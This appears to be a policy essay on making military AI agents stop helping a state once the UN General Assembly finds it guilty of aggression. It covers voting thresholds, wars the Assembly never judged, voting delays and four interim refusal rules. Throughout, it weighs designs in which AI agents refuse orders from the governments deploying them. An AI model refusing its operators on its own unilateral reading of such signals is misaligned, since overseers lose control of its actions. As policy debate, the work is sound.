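Most of the support was lost before the United States changed its position on Ukraine. The nuclear safety resolution of July 2024, which demanded an end to Russia's aggression, received 99 votes while the United States still firmly backed Ukraine, and support had fallen by only six more votes by February 2025. The comparison isn't exact because the July resolution had a narrower subject. The war in Gaza began between the 2023 and 2024 votes, and many governments accused the West of a double standard over it. That may explain part of the earlier fall, though it is hard to prove from roll calls.

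If a finding of aggression stands until the Assembly revokes it, later shifts in how states vote don't by themselves change the agent's record. A change of government in one powerful country could still affect the vote on the next war, because a country that gathered votes for one victim may lobby against another.

### Comparing majority thresholds

The Assembly's rule requires at least two yes votes for every no vote. ES-11/1 won 97% of the yes and no votes, and the 141 states in favour were 73% of all members. ES-11/7 won 84% of the yes and no votes, but only 48% of all members voted for it. A designer who considers 48% too little support could make the agent wait for yes votes from more than half of all members, currently 97 states, or from two thirds, currently 129.

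| Resolution | For–against | Share of yes and no votes | Share of all members at the time | More than half of members? | Two thirds of members? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 498 (V), China in Korea, 1951 | 44–7 | 86% | 73% | Yes | Yes |
| ES-9/1, Golan Heights, 1982 | 86–21 | 80% | 55% | Yes | No |
| 44/240, Panama, 1989 | 75–20 | 79% | 47% | No | No |
| ES-11/1, Ukraine, 2022 | 141–5 | 97% | 73% | Yes | Yes |
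| ES-11/7, Ukraine, 2025 | 93–18 | 84% | 48% | No | No |
| 80/223, occupied Ukraine, December 2025 | 79–16 | 83% | 41% | No | No |
| ES-11/10, Ukraine, 2026 | 107–12 | 90% | 55% | Yes | No |

The stricter rules have a political effect, even though they look neutral. Requiring more than half of the members would have removed the finding against the United States over Panama. Requiring two thirds would also have removed the finding against Israel, leaving only those against China and Russia. Allies of a powerful state can seldom defend its invasion openly, but they can abstain, and when the threshold is based on all members, an abstention has the same effect as a no vote.

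Requiring 97 votes also makes a finding much easier to block. To defeat ES-11/1, Russia would have had to persuade 132 supporters to abstain under the Assembly's own rule, but only 45 under the 97-vote rule. Small states already skip votes that might offend a patron, and so many do it that in 2022 the US State Department began scoring absences much like abstentions in its annual report on UN voting. States that lose their vote over unpaid dues would also count against a victim.

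Under the current rule, defeating a resolution takes the fewest changed votes when supporters switch to voting no. ES-11/7 would have failed if 20 of its 93 supporters had voted no, if 29 abstainers had voted no, or if 58 supporters had abstained. ES-11/1 would have passed even if every state that abstained or stayed away had voted against it.

### Counting people and regions

Each UN member has one vote, so Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same weight as India. Based on UN population estimates for 2024, if all 193 members voted yes or no, the 129 least populous could in theory carry a resolution with about 9% of the world's people, and the 65 least populous could block one with just under 1%. Abstentions make these shares smaller. Only 111 states voted yes or no on ES-11/7. At that turnout, 74 states with 1.5% of the world's population could pass a text, and 38 states with 0.2%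 could stop one.

Small states have never formed such a coalition and have little reason to. But a condemned government could fairly say that the vote did not represent humanity. Wessel and Deen found that the states backing Ukraine never contained a majority of the world's population, because about half of all people live in countries that abstained, including China and India.

The result of weighting votes by population depends heavily on how the weighting treats countries that voted neither yes nor no. By 2024 population estimates, the states that voted for ES-11/1 hold about 42% of the world's people, but about 94% of the people in states that voted yes or no. For ES-11/7 the shares are about 27% and 76%. Both resolutions would therefore pass a two-thirds test that counted only the people in states that voted yes or no, but fail one that counted the whole world's population.

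Weighting votes by population would also bring back the veto, because China and India together have about 35% of the world's people, enough to block any text that needed two thirds. Each government would also cast its country's whole weight, whether or not it holds elections. Weighting by economic output has a similar defect. By Wessel and Deen's count, the yes side's share of world output fell from about three quarters in the early votes to about half on ES-11/7, and a major reason was that the United States had changed its vote.

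A cross-regional test seems more promising, such as requiring at least two yes votes for every no in each of the five regional groups. ES-11/1 passes easily. ES-11/7 passes in four groups but fails in Africa, where the vote was 13 to 8 and changing one no to a yes would have been enough to pass. A stricter test would require more than half of each group's members to vote yes. ES-11/1 barely passes, with yes votes from 28 of the 54 African states, and ES-11/7 fails in three groups.

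If every regional group had to agree, any one group could block a finding. In the Eastern European group, eight of the 23 states could do so by voting no, so Russia would need only seven partners. Requiring four of the five groups to agree would prevent a single group from blocking a finding. It would still treat the Western and Eastern European groups as independent, although EU members sit in both and usually vote together.

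### How many independent judgments a vote contains

The case for trusting a large majority goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet. He showed in 1785 that if each judge in a group is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, the chance that most of them are wrong shrinks quickly as the group grows. The Assembly has some features that help make its majorities reliable. Its members have conflicting interests, no single state can stop a finding, and a state making a false accusation has to persuade governments that gain nothing from it.

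The reliability of the vote as a test of aggression depends on states' errors being independent. If 90 states vote on a lawful war, and each independently has a 30% chance of wrongly voting to condemn it, the chance of reaching the 60 votes needed for a false finding is about one in a trillion.

Now put the same states into five blocs of 18, with each bloc copying its leader. A false finding needs four of the five leaders to be wrong, because three blocs have only 54 votes. The chance is

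5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.031,

or about 3%. With three blocs of 30, two mistaken leaders are enough, and the chance rises to about 22%. The Assembly would report at least 60 votes for the finding in every case, and nobody could see from the total how many separate judgments lay behind it.

Statisticians have a formula for cases between these extremes. If *n* states make errors with an average correlation of *ρ* between any two of them, the vote carries about as much information as

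*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent votes. In the example with five blocs, *ρ* is 17/89 and the formula gives exactly 5. For the 146 states that voted yes or no on ES-11/1, a correlation of only 0.1 would leave about nine independent judgments. Adding more states would barely help, since the number can never exceed 1/*ρ*, which is ten here.

Nine judgments are still useful and probably better than one government's opinion of its own war. But nobody has measured *ρ* for errors about aggression. We can't get it directly from ideal points, because they reflect how often states vote alike, not how often they err together. When states all condemn an obvious invasion, for example, they agree because they are looking at the same facts, which is what a designer wants.

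The most informative votes are the ones that a state's political alignment would not predict. When a state that buys Russian weapons votes to condemn Russia, or an American ally votes to condemn the United States, its usual ties cannot explain the vote. An AI agent could report how many of these votes a finding received. It should not use the number as a trigger, since choosing which ties to count would give the agent's designer wide discretion. The number would work better as a warning, because a review panel would have good reason to re-examine any future finding that passed with votes from only one camp.

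States can also make the same error because they rely on the same information. Most foreign ministries have no satellites of their own and depend on a few intelligence services and news agencies. In the weeks before the Iraq war of 2003, governments with quite different interests wrongly believed that Iraq had chemical weapons. Relying on the same sources hardly matters when an invasion is open, but when it is disputed who fired first at sea, 140 votes might be based on one country's radar recording.

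### If a vote could switch off military AI

All of this evidence comes from votes that had little direct effect. Crisis Group notes that a UN vote "can be an alibi for not doing much about the war". Governments would treat the vote differently if a finding of aggression disabled some of a country's military planning software.

The Ukraine resolutions seem to have lost about a third of their supporters when they carried a practical consequence. On 24 March 2022, 140 states supported a humanitarian resolution that blamed Russia. Two weeks later, only 93 voted to suspend Russia from the Human Rights Council, while 24 voted against and 58 abstained. Support fell by a similar amount for the reparations resolution that November. DIIS counts only ten African votes for the suspension and fifteen for reparations.

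Other objections contributed to the drop. Some governments dislike using human rights bodies to punish anyone, and some asked why Russia should pay when the colonial powers never had. The drop still gives a rough idea of how other resolutions would fare if votes had consequences. If ES-11/1 lost a third of its yes votes and gained nineteen noes, as happened in the suspension vote, it would still pass, 94 to 24. With the same changes, the Panama resolution would get 50 votes to 39 and fall short of the required two-thirds. A landslide would probably still pass if it had consequences, but a finding against a well-connected state might not.

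The accused state would also lobby harder. In 2006, the economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found that US aid to a country rises substantially while it holds a temporary seat on the Security Council and falls again afterwards, presumably because a vote on the Council is worth more. An Assembly vote that could interrupt a military operation would be worth more too, and the pressure would increase most on small states that depend on one patron.

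Much of that effort would go into the wording. If the restraint applies only when a resolution names a state and calls its use of force unlawful, that state could offer to accept a ceasefire demand, or tell friendly states to abstain, in exchange for leaving its name out. The sponsors might agree, since a ceasefire text with 150 votes can look like a bigger success than a condemnation with 90. The Assembly would then appear more united, but its resolutions would trigger the restraint less often.

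It is safer to publish the rule and expect some votes to be lost than to keep it secret in the hope that states will go on voting as they do now. If the rule were secret, other governments could not check whether it worked, and the deploying government would find out anyway the first time its agents refused an order. How many votes are lost depends on how widely governments adopt the rule. If only a few small states had such agents, nobody would spend much to influence a vote about them, whereas a rule covering American or Chinese forces would make every draft resolution that named either country a major diplomatic fight.

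Many such drafts would never be introduced. A sponsor risks angering the state it names, and today that state suffers mainly embarrassment. If that state stood to lose part of its military capacity, it would threaten the sponsor before there was a text to vote on, and the voting record would not show the threat.

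## Wars on which the Assembly does not vote

The Assembly judges a war only if a state submits a draft resolution and enough others support it. Otherwise, an AI agent that looks up the war finds no entry, so its designers must decide in advance what a missing entry means. In 2026 the United States attacked Venezuela, and then the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Many governments and lawyers called both attacks unlawful, but the Assembly judged neither.

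### Venezuela

More than 150 US aircraft took part in the raid of 3 January, and Venezuelan officials at first counted at least 80 dead. Venezuela wrote to the Security Council the same day, saying that the United States had violated Article 2(4) and asking the Council to condemn the aggression (Security Council Report, *Venezuela*, 2026). The victim had therefore requested the kind of finding that a restraint would need.

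Just Security's *U.S. Allies and Adversaries’ Reactions to Operation Absolute Resolve to Capture Maduro* collects what states said when the Council met on 5 January. Colombia and Russia called the raid an act of aggression, as did Uganda, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement, and Eritrea, speaking for a smaller group that includes Venezuela. Responding to the American argument, South Africa said that arresting a suspect on another state's territory without its consent violates that state's sovereignty, whatever the suspect has done.

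Most American allies were vaguer. France said the operation ran counter to the principle of non-use of force, and Denmark spoke of a "dangerous precedent". Britain, Greece and Latvia affirmed international law in general terms and said that Maduro had no legitimate claim to power. Argentina praised the raid. Panama, which the United States had invaded in 1989, restated the rule against intervention but condemned no one.

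These speeches led to no vote. A month later, Security Council Report's *February 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) found that nobody had proposed a Council text or tried to bring the matter to the Assembly. According to Gaston, the Assembly had still not taken it up when the session ended in September. The American veto explains why a Council draft seemed pointless, but it does not explain why nobody tried to bring the matter to the Assembly.

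Security Council Report thinks that no state or group was willing to lead. Some European governments feared that criticism would cost them American support for Ukraine. Colombia had spoken strongly, but it was repairing relations with Washington, and on 8 January its president received an invitation to the White House. China and Russia were unlikely to act without a request from Venezuela, whose new government, under Maduro's former vice-president, now had to deal with the United States. Russia could also be accused of hypocrisy over Ukraine. The Non-Aligned Movement's coordinating bureau condemned the raid as an "act of aggression", but the movement organises far fewer drafts than it did during the Cold War.

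None of these reasons concerns whether the raid was lawful. A condemnation might have passed. If two thirds of the movement's roughly 120 members had voted for one, it would have passed even with 40 votes against, twice as many as the Panama resolution received. This estimate is rough because the United States would have lobbied hard against a condemnation.

In October 2025, as US forces gathered in the Caribbean, Russia had circulated a much milder text, a draft Council statement that apparently named neither Venezuela nor the United States and asked states to show restraint. The United States opposed it, and Russia withdrew it. An agent that monitored only votes would have missed this attempt.

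### Iran

On 28 February the United States and Israel struck about twenty Iranian cities and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The Security Council met the same day. PassBlue's *UN Security Council Falls Short of Fully Condemning US-Israeli Attack on Iran* (2026) reports that Russia called the attack an "unprovoked act of armed aggression" and Pakistan called it a violation of international law, while the five European members did not condemn it outright. Guterres condemned both the strikes and Iran's retaliation against its neighbours.

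Richard Gowan of Crisis Group told PassBlue that the Europeans want to keep the United States engaged in their security, which "vastly reduces their leeway" to criticise its actions elsewhere. He added that Britain and France had limited sympathy for Iran after years of frustrating nuclear diplomacy and a crackdown on protesters.

In March the Council adopted Resolution 2817, which condemned Iran's attacks on Jordan and six Gulf states and determined that they breached international law, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Adopts Resolution on Iran and Gulf States* (2026). Thirteen members voted in favour, and China and Russia abstained. The resolution did not mention the American and Israeli strikes, according to The New Arab's *UN Security Council demands Iran halt attacks on Gulf states*. A rival Russian draft failed, Mishra (2026) reported in *Security Council adopts Gulf-backed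 resolution condemning Iran attacks; Russia bid fails*.

The finding against Iran may well be correct, because a state under attack has no general right to attack its neighbours. But an agent that searched the UN's resolutions for the aggressor in this war would find only Iran, and might infer that the United States and Israel were defending themselves.

On 7 April China and Russia vetoed the draft on shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, which had eleven votes in favour. The veto required the Assembly to hold a debate. According to the United Nations transcript of 16 April, Russia used it to condemn American and Israeli aggression and argued that the vetoed text could have become a "carte blanche" for more. China criticised the US blockade but also said that it did not agree with Iran's attacks on the Gulf states. Kuwait, speaking for six Arab states, announced that they would prepare a new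 draft on navigation. Delegates repeatedly raised the February strikes but had no text on them to vote on.

An Assembly resolution against Iran would probably have passed. Kuwait counted 136 co-sponsors for Resolution 2817. If all of them had voted for the same text in the Assembly, it would have passed even with the other 57 members against it. The Gulf states already had a Council resolution, which carries more legal weight, so they needed an Assembly resolution less. The Assembly may therefore hold no vote when its members broadly agree, as well as when they are deadlocked.

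A resolution against the United States and Israel would have been much harder to pass. The Gulf states were under Iranian fire and relied on American protection. Iran could have submitted a draft itself, but other states could have amended it to condemn Iran too, as they amended the American text on Ukraine in 2025. In the Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint*, the lawyer Davit Khachatryan argued that the Assembly could use Uniting for Peace to call the strikes a violation of Article 2(4), but no emergency session on Iran followed.

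As of early December 2026, no Assembly resolution appears to have characterised the original strikes. Gaston lists none in the session that ended in September. Raman, Win and Unnikrishnan's (2026) digest of UN developments from April to June records Assembly resolutions on conflict diamonds, neutrality and border disputes, but none on the strikes. Global Issues reported that in October's debate on the sanctions-panel veto, China complained of "two rounds of strikes" during negotiations, but this was one delegation's speech.

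The dispute continued in the meantime. The two sides agreed in June to cease hostilities, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly president welcomes announcement of U.S.-Iran deal* (2026), but Iran was still demanding an end to the blockade in late September. Al-Monitor's *At UN, 80 countries demand reopening of Hormuz, condemn Iran, Houthi attacks* (2026) reported that some 80 countries jointly condemned Iran over the strait that month. On 3 December, the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV reported in *Iran’s UN envoy says Persian Gulf security cannot be ensured at expense* (2026) that the envoy was still citing Article 3(c) of the 1974 definition against the United States.

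### Kosovo, Iraq and Georgia

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for eleven weeks in 1999, during the conflict in Kosovo, without the Security Council's authorisation. Two days after the bombing began, Belarus, India and Russia asked the Council to declare it a flagrant violation of the Charter. Their draft resolution lost by 3 votes to 12. Nobody brought a similar text to a vote in the Assembly. NATO's members did not seek the Assembly's approval either, probably because they could not count on a two-thirds majority. That December the Assembly adopted a resolution on human rights in Kosovo without judging the bombing. An independent commission later called the campaign "illegal but legitimate".

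Before invading Iraq in March 2003, the United States, Britain and Spain dropped a draft resolution that would have supported their case for force, because they lacked the votes in the Security Council. Arab and non-aligned governments then discussed an emergency session of the Assembly. The United States wrote to governments saying it would regard such a session as directed against it, and none took place. Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General, said in 2004 that the invasion was illegal.

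Georgia and Russia fought a five-day war in August 2008. The Council did not vote on any draft about it, and Russia could have vetoed any draft that blamed it. In September 2009 the Assembly adopted a Georgian text on the right of displaced people to return to Abkhazia and South Ossetia, by 48 votes to 19 with 78 abstentions. That text did not address who had broken the law. The Assembly has returned to the subject regularly, most recently in Resolution 80/264 of June 2026, which Raman and colleagues list, but in seventeen years it has evidently not judged the war itself. An inquiry for the European Union found that Georgia's opening bombardment had no legal justification and that much of Russia's response went far beyond reasonable defence.

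### What separates the wars that reached a vote

| War | Draft in the Security Council | Result there | In the Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grenada, 1983 | Guyana, Nicaragua and Zimbabwe condemn the invasion | US veto | Condemned, 108–9–27 |
| Panama, 1989 | Seven non-aligned members condemn the invasion | Veto by France, the UK and the US | Condemned, 75–20–40 |
| Kosovo, 1999 | Belarus, India and Russia condemn the bombing | Defeated, 3–12 | No text on the bombing |
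| Iraq, 2003 | None condemning the invasion reaches a vote | – | No session |
| Georgia, 2008 | None reaches a vote | – | Texts on displaced people only |
| Ukraine, 2022 | Albania and the US condemn the invasion | Russian veto | Condemned, 141–5–35 |
| Venezuela, 2026 | None | – | Nothing |
| Iran, 2026 | Russia offers a rival to Resolution 2817 | Failed | Debate on Hormuz, no text |

The Assembly condemned the American invasions of Grenada in 1983 and Panama in 1989, so power alone does not protect an attacker. Scale does not explain which wars the Assembly votes on either. Grenada had about 100,000 people, while Iraq, whose invasion the Assembly did not vote on, had some 25 million and was occupied for years. The Assembly also did not vote on the Venezuela raid, which analysts widely regard as unlawful according to Security Council Report, so it does not simply pick the clearest violations.

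In all three wars that the Assembly condemned, Council members had first forced a vote on a draft condemnation, and a permanent member had vetoed it. This did not happen in any of the other five. But governments usually force such a vote when they already expect support, so the veto may be a sign of willing sponsors more than a cause of the Assembly's condemnation. Eight well-known wars are also too few to establish a rule.

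Panama and Venezuela are the closest comparison. In both, US forces seized a Latin American ruler whom American prosecutors had charged with drug offences and whom many governments disliked. Colombia sat on the Council both times. In 1989 it was one of seven sponsors of the condemnation. In 2026 it called the meeting and spoke of aggression, but proposed no text. The law had not changed between the two raids, but Colombia had more to fear from Washington in 2026 because President Trump had been threatening it too.

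The loss of the victim's government explains the lack of a vote less well. Grenada's government had collapsed and Panama had a new president whom the United States supported, yet other states took up both cases. China and Russia may have waited for Venezuela to ask, but other member states did not have to.

Whether the Assembly votes on a war seems to depend mostly on whether a group of states can bear the consequences of offending the attacker. Non-aligned governments could in the 1980s, and the United States and Europe could in 2022, when the attacker was Russia. This explanation fits the eight wars reasonably well, but states' ability to bear those consequences would be hard to measure in advance, and one could make the explanation fit almost any outcome afterwards.

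Some wars also go without a vote because few governments care enough about them. Gaston lists the fighting between Afghanistan and Pakistan and the civil war in Sudan, which has foreign backers, among the conflicts that the Assembly did not take up in 2025–26. No permanent member was the main attacker in either conflict, so the lack of a vote need not reflect a permanent member's influence.

### What silence should mean to an agent

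Suppose a planner preparing another raid on Venezuela truthfully tells an AI agent that no UN body has found the first one unlawful. An agent that treated the lack of a finding as permission would drop its doubts about the new raid.

One could defend reading silence as permission by arguing that somebody would have brought a flagrantly illegal war to a vote. This argument has force for some states. Suppose again that the Assembly condemns 1 lawful war in 200, and start from even odds. If it condemns 60% of an isolated state's unlawful wars, silence lowers the chance that a war by that state is unlawful from 50% to about 29%. If it condemns 5% of an influential state's unlawful wars, silence lowers the chance only to about 49%. These numbers are invented, but the Venezuela case suggests that the condemnation rate for the United States can be very low. An agent that applied the isolated state's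 discount to every state would give influential states a benefit of the doubt that the evidence did not support, so reading silence as permission gives the most freedom to the states best able to prevent a vote.

If the agent leaves its odds of aggression unchanged when the Assembly doesn't vote, it loses a little real evidence about isolated states. But the alternative is to estimate each government's influence, and designers would find it hard to do that without bringing in their own politics.

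The simplest restraint is triggered only by an Assembly determination, so without one the agent keeps working whether it reads the Assembly's silence as permission or reads nothing into it. The two readings lead to different conduct once the agent has another check. For example, an agent that had flagged the Venezuela raid under Article 3(a) would clear the flag after a few weeks of silence if it read silence as permission, but would keep the flag until someone had answered the legal question if it read nothing into silence.

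The opposite default, refusing all help until the Assembly has approved a war, would be worse. The Assembly seldom declares a particular use of force lawful, and most acts of self-defence never come before it. Kuwait, for example, would have had to shoot down Iranian missiles without its AI systems, because nobody had drafted a resolution approving its defence.

An agent's record could at least show why there is no finding. "No draft submitted" would apply to Venezuela, and "text adopted, question left open" to Georgia. "Draft defeated" would be somewhat more informative, because it would mean that governments had considered the accusation and declined to support it. The agent should still interpret a defeat with care, since five of the twelve votes against the Kosovo draft came from members of NATO, the alliance doing the bombing.

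Better record-keeping would still leave the restraint unequal. A rule triggered only by Assembly determinations would have restrained Russia's AI agents from March 2022 but American agents in neither war of 2026, and Russia could fairly call that selective. A partial remedy could be a standing rule requiring the Assembly to vote on whether each major cross-border attack was lawful, much as the veto initiative already requires it to hold a debate without waiting for a sponsor. Small states would no longer have to come forward as accusers, and a failed motion would be better evidence than the absence of a vote, although states would still have to vote in public under pressure from the accused. The Assembly would also have to agree on which attacks counted, and a government that called its raid an arrest would argue that the rule did not apply.

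## The time between the outbreak of war and a vote

Even when the Assembly condemns a war, it votes days or weeks after the fighting starts. An AI agent built to follow the Assembly therefore needs an interim rule for how to act before the Assembly votes.

### Days from first force to an adopted text

The table gives the delay for eight wars on which the Assembly adopted a text after a veto. The day counts are differences between calendar dates, so zero means both events fell on the same date.

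| War | First use of force | Veto | Adopted text | Force to veto | Veto to text | Total days | Whom the text blames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suez, 1956 | 29 October | 30 October | 2 November | 1 | 3 | 4 | Israel, for breaking the 1949 armistice; calls for a ceasefire |
| Hungary, 1956 | 24 October | 4 November | 4 November | 11 | 0 | 11 | The Soviet Union |
| India–Pakistan, 1971 | 3 December | 4 December | 7 December | 1 | 3 | 4 | Nobody |
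| Afghanistan, 1979–80 | 25 December | 7 January | 14 January | 13 | 7 | 20 | Names nobody |
| Grenada, 1983 | 25 October | 27 October | 2 November | 2 | 6 | 8 | Names nobody |
| Panama, 1989 | 20 December | 23 December | 29 December | 3 | 6 | 9 | The United States |
| Crimea, 2014 | 27 February | 15 March | 27 March | 16 | 12 | 28 | Names nobody |
| Ukraine, 2022 | 24 February | 25 February | 2 March | 1 | 5 | 6 | Russia |

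Most of the veto dates come from *General Assembly Responses to Conflict and Crisis Situations* (Gaston, Nickel and Hinkhouse, 2026). Two of its dates need correcting. It dates the Suez resolution to 4 November, but the vote record for the UN General Assembly's *Question considered by the Security Council at its 749th and 750th meetings* (1956) gives 2 November. It also counts the 1971 delay from a veto on 13 December, six days after the Assembly had voted, although the Soviet Union had vetoed two earlier drafts on 4 and 5 December.

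Some of the starting dates are open to argument. Soviet troops first entered Budapest on 24 October 1956 and returned in much greater force on 4 November. The Assembly responded on the day of the second assault, 11 days after the first entry. In 1971 the usual starting date is Pakistan's air strikes of 3 December, but Indian troops had been fighting inside East Pakistan since about 21 November. Counting from then would make the delay about 16 days instead of four. An agent that counts days from the outbreak of war first has to decide which starting date to use.

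The median delay is eight and a half days, but most of these texts do not contain a determination by the Assembly, so an agent waiting for one would usually have waited longer. The texts on Panama and Ukraine clearly do contain one, and they came after nine and six days. The first Hungary text condemned the use of Soviet forces, but the Assembly did not declare that the Soviet Union was violating Hungary's independence and the Charter until 12 December, 49 days after the first intervention. Its finding against China in Korea came more than three months after Chinese troops crossed the border, and its finding on the Golan Heights came 53 days after Israel extended its law there.

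The Assembly also acted faster on these eight wars than it usually does. Gaston and colleagues studied 46 conflicts and found that the Assembly adopted a text on average 1.3 months after a veto, with averages of just under 17 days in emergency special sessions and 2.2 months in regular sessions. The average in the table is about five days. These averages all exclude wars on which the Assembly never voted.

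### Where the days go

The time before the veto varies most, from one day to 16. In the case of Afghanistan, the Assembly voted twenty days after Soviet troops crossed the border on 25 December 1979. Nine days passed before anyone asked for a Security Council meeting, which several dozen states did in a letter dated 3 January (UN Security Council, 1980). The Soviet veto came four days later. The Council then suspended its meeting on a Monday evening and referred the war to the Assembly after resuming on the Wednesday (UN Security Council, 1980). The emergency session opened the next day and took four more days to vote.

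In Crimea, the main difficulty was that soldiers without insignia had taken over the peninsula and Russia denied they were its own. The Security Council did not vote on a draft resolution until 15 March 2014, the day before the referendum that Russia used to justify the annexation.

The Assembly waits for the Council more out of habit than because the law requires it. Gaston and colleagues found that it acted without a prior veto, an expected veto or a Council resolution in only five of the 46 situations. They write that it defers to regional bodies in the same way. After the Myanmar coup of February 2021, for example, the Assembly seems to have waited to see whether Southeast Asian governments could negotiate a solution, and it adopted its resolution in June.

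Convening takes less time when delegates are already gathered. On 4 November 1956 the Security Council met on Hungary at 3 a.m. The Soviet ambassador asked for a postponement because he had no official information, and Hungary's representative had been unable to reach Budapest. The Council nevertheless voted on a draft, recorded the Soviet veto and called an emergency session by 5:25 a.m., according to *164. Editorial Note* from the US State Department's Office of the Historian. The Assembly adopted its text that day. It could act this quickly because it was already in New York for the Suez crisis and the American draft had been under negotiation before the second Soviet assault, according to United Nations University's *2nd emergency special session* (2024).

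In 2022, with a weekend in between, convening took three days, from the veto on a Friday to the first meeting on the Monday.

Drafting has seldom been the main cause of delay. During the Suez crisis, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles introduced a text on the evening the session opened, and the Assembly adopted it by 64 votes to 5, with 6 abstentions, about ten hours after the opening (the Office of the Historian's *467. Editorial Note*). The draft that Russia vetoed on the second day of its invasion of Ukraine already contained the key words, as quoted in Global Issues' *Security Council vote sets up emergency UN General Assembly session on Ukraine* (2022). Governments spent much of the next five days gathering sponsors and making speeches.

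The days between the outbreak of war and a vote can still be useful. Canada abstained on the Suez resolution because it did nothing to arrange a peace settlement, and its foreign minister, Lester Pearson, wanted a UN force to keep the peace while one was negotiated. When the Assembly votes overnight, its members also have to rely on what they know at the time. They knew enough to judge the case of Hungary, but they probably would not know enough to judge a disputed clash at sea.

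### Operations that end before the Assembly meets

The US raid on Venezuela was over within hours, and the American and Israeli strikes on Iran killed the country's supreme leader on the first day. A vote after four days, the shortest delay in the table, would have come too late to affect the raid or those opening strikes. But the campaign against Iran was still escalating nearly a week later, so a vote within four days could have restrained AI agents for the rest of it. The United States already controlled Grenada by the time the Assembly deplored the invasion.

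Some of the slowest votes have followed the shortest operations. Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor on 7 June 1981, and the Assembly called the strike an act of aggression on 13 November, more than five months later. The Security Council had condemned the raid within two weeks, so an agent that followed only the Assembly would have missed the earlier finding. After the United States bombed Libya in April 1986 and vetoed a Council draft about it, the Assembly did not vote until its next session, about seven months later. Gaston and colleagues attribute delays like this partly to the long recess the Assembly then took and partly to a lack of urgency. Condemning a raid is less urgent once it has ended because there is no attack left to stop.

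A vote has much more effect in a long war. By the fourth anniversary of Russia's invasion, the six days before the vote made up about 0.4% of the war. An agent that stopped helping Russia on the seventh day would have withheld help for nearly all of the war, but it would still have helped with the attempt to take Kyiv in the opening days, when Russia might have won.

Militaries using AI may now make more decisions in those first days. *America's First War in Age of LLMs Exposes Myth of AI Alignment* (Salvaggio, 2026), an opinion piece arguing that AI makes war easier to wage, cites two newspaper reports about the strikes on Iran. The Wall Street Journal reported that military officials used Claude for advice on targeting hours after President Trump had blacklisted Anthropic. The Washington Post reported that Claude, combined with Palantir's Maven system and US military data, was turning "weeks-long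 battle planning into real-time operations". These reports don't establish how much the model contributed to any particular strike. If they are broadly right, though, a delay of six days covers far more AI-assisted work than it would have in 2022.

Much of the help AI can give with a war comes before the fighting starts, when the Assembly has nothing to vote on. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, argue that research on military AI has concentrated on the battlefield and neglected the decision to go to war. They describe two ways AI could affect that decision. A decision-support system could predict how an enemy will respond or recommend a course of action to leaders. An automated defence could also start a war itself, for example when underwater drones from two navies react to each other or a system answers a cyberattack. In the second case, the AI would use force first,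 and no outside body could judge it in time.

Planning is hard to restrain because armed forces routinely plan for wars they never fight. An agent that refused to work on any plan to invade a neighbour would refuse much ordinary contingency planning. But if it agreed to all such work, an aggressor could have a complete set of target lists on the eve of war, and would still have them if the agent refused the next request.

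### Four interim rules

The four rules below are based on different assumptions about a war the Assembly has not yet judged. The table describes agents on both sides when they all follow the same rule.

| Rule | First hour | First day | First week | Who suffers when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help until a vote | Helps both sides | Helps both sides | Stops helping the aggressor if the Assembly names it | The attacked state |
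| Refuse offensive tasks until a vote | Refuses strikes for both sides; allows air defence | Same | Resumes for the victim if the Assembly names the aggressor | A victim that needs to strike back |
| Apply the first-use presumption | Refuses the side known to have fired first | Same, unless evidence rebuts the presumption | Same, until a vote | A state that struck first lawfully, or one framed for doing so |
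| Wait for earlier signals | Helps both sides | May have a Secretary-General's statement or a vetoed draft | May have an Assembly draft with sponsors | The attacked state at first; later, a state that rivals accuse |

A rule that agents keep helping until a vote produces no false refusals in the meantime, and other states can easily check whether an agent has followed it. But a government that knows its agents will stop when the Assembly votes will try to finish the AI-assisted work before then and will lobby for a longer debate. Erskine and Miller warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust what a computer produces. Because of this bias, officers might take an agent's continued help as a sign that the war had passed its lawful-use checks.

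Agents that refuse all offensive tasks would have refused to plan Russia's missile strikes in the first hour, but they would also have refused to help Ukraine strike the airfields from which Russian bombers were taking off. A designer can soften the rule by allowing interception of incoming missiles, evacuation and medical work, and perhaps any operation inside the state's own recognised borders. A harder problem is that the Assembly may never vote. In the 2026 war with Iran, agents would have kept refusing every state indefinitely. Kuwait's agents could have shot down Iranian missiles but could not have helped to destroy the launchers. The rule also treats a state that had months to prepare its plans the same as one that began planning when it was attacked.

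The first-use presumption avoids this by treating the side that struck first differently from the side that was struck. It works well for an invasion with tanks and missiles that everyone can see, but badly for Israel's air strikes of June 1967, which began the Six-Day War and which many lawyers still defend as lawful self-defence against an imminent attack. It also gives governments a reason to stage an incident. In August 1939 German agents faked a Polish attack on a radio station at Gleiwitz, and the next day Hitler cited Polish border attacks to justify invading Poland. An AI agent that had only the German government's account would have presumed that Poland was the aggressor.

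Like the Assembly vote, the fourth rule keeps the judgment outside the government, but it relies on evidence that is available sooner. In Ukraine's case, Guterres said on the day of the invasion that it was against the Charter, and the vetoed draft resolution, which had 82 co-sponsors, followed a day later.

A vetoed draft is probably the best early signal, because governments have voted on its wording. Acting on it would have cut the wait from six days to one in Ukraine and from nine days to three in Panama. The agent would have to check that the draft names a state, says that the state's use of force was unlawful, and got the nine votes needed to pass without a veto. The last condition excludes drafts like the one against NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, which got three votes. A vetoed draft would not have helped with the raid on Venezuela or the first strikes on Iran, since no draft condemning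 either came to a vote.

The number of sponsors is a weaker signal. It predicts how a vote will go, but a state can sponsor a text without having looked closely at the facts, and a text that assigns no blame can have as many sponsors as a condemnation.

The Secretary-General comments within hours, but the statements differ in strength. Guterres only expressed concern about the raid on Venezuela, but he condemned both the strikes on Iran and Iran's retaliation on the first day, so a rule that stopped every state he condemned would have stopped the United States, Israel and Iran. Kofi Annan did not call the invasion of Iraq illegal until a year and a half after it began. Permanent members of the Security Council can also put pressure on the Secretary-General, because any of them can veto a candidate for the office, including one seeking a second term.

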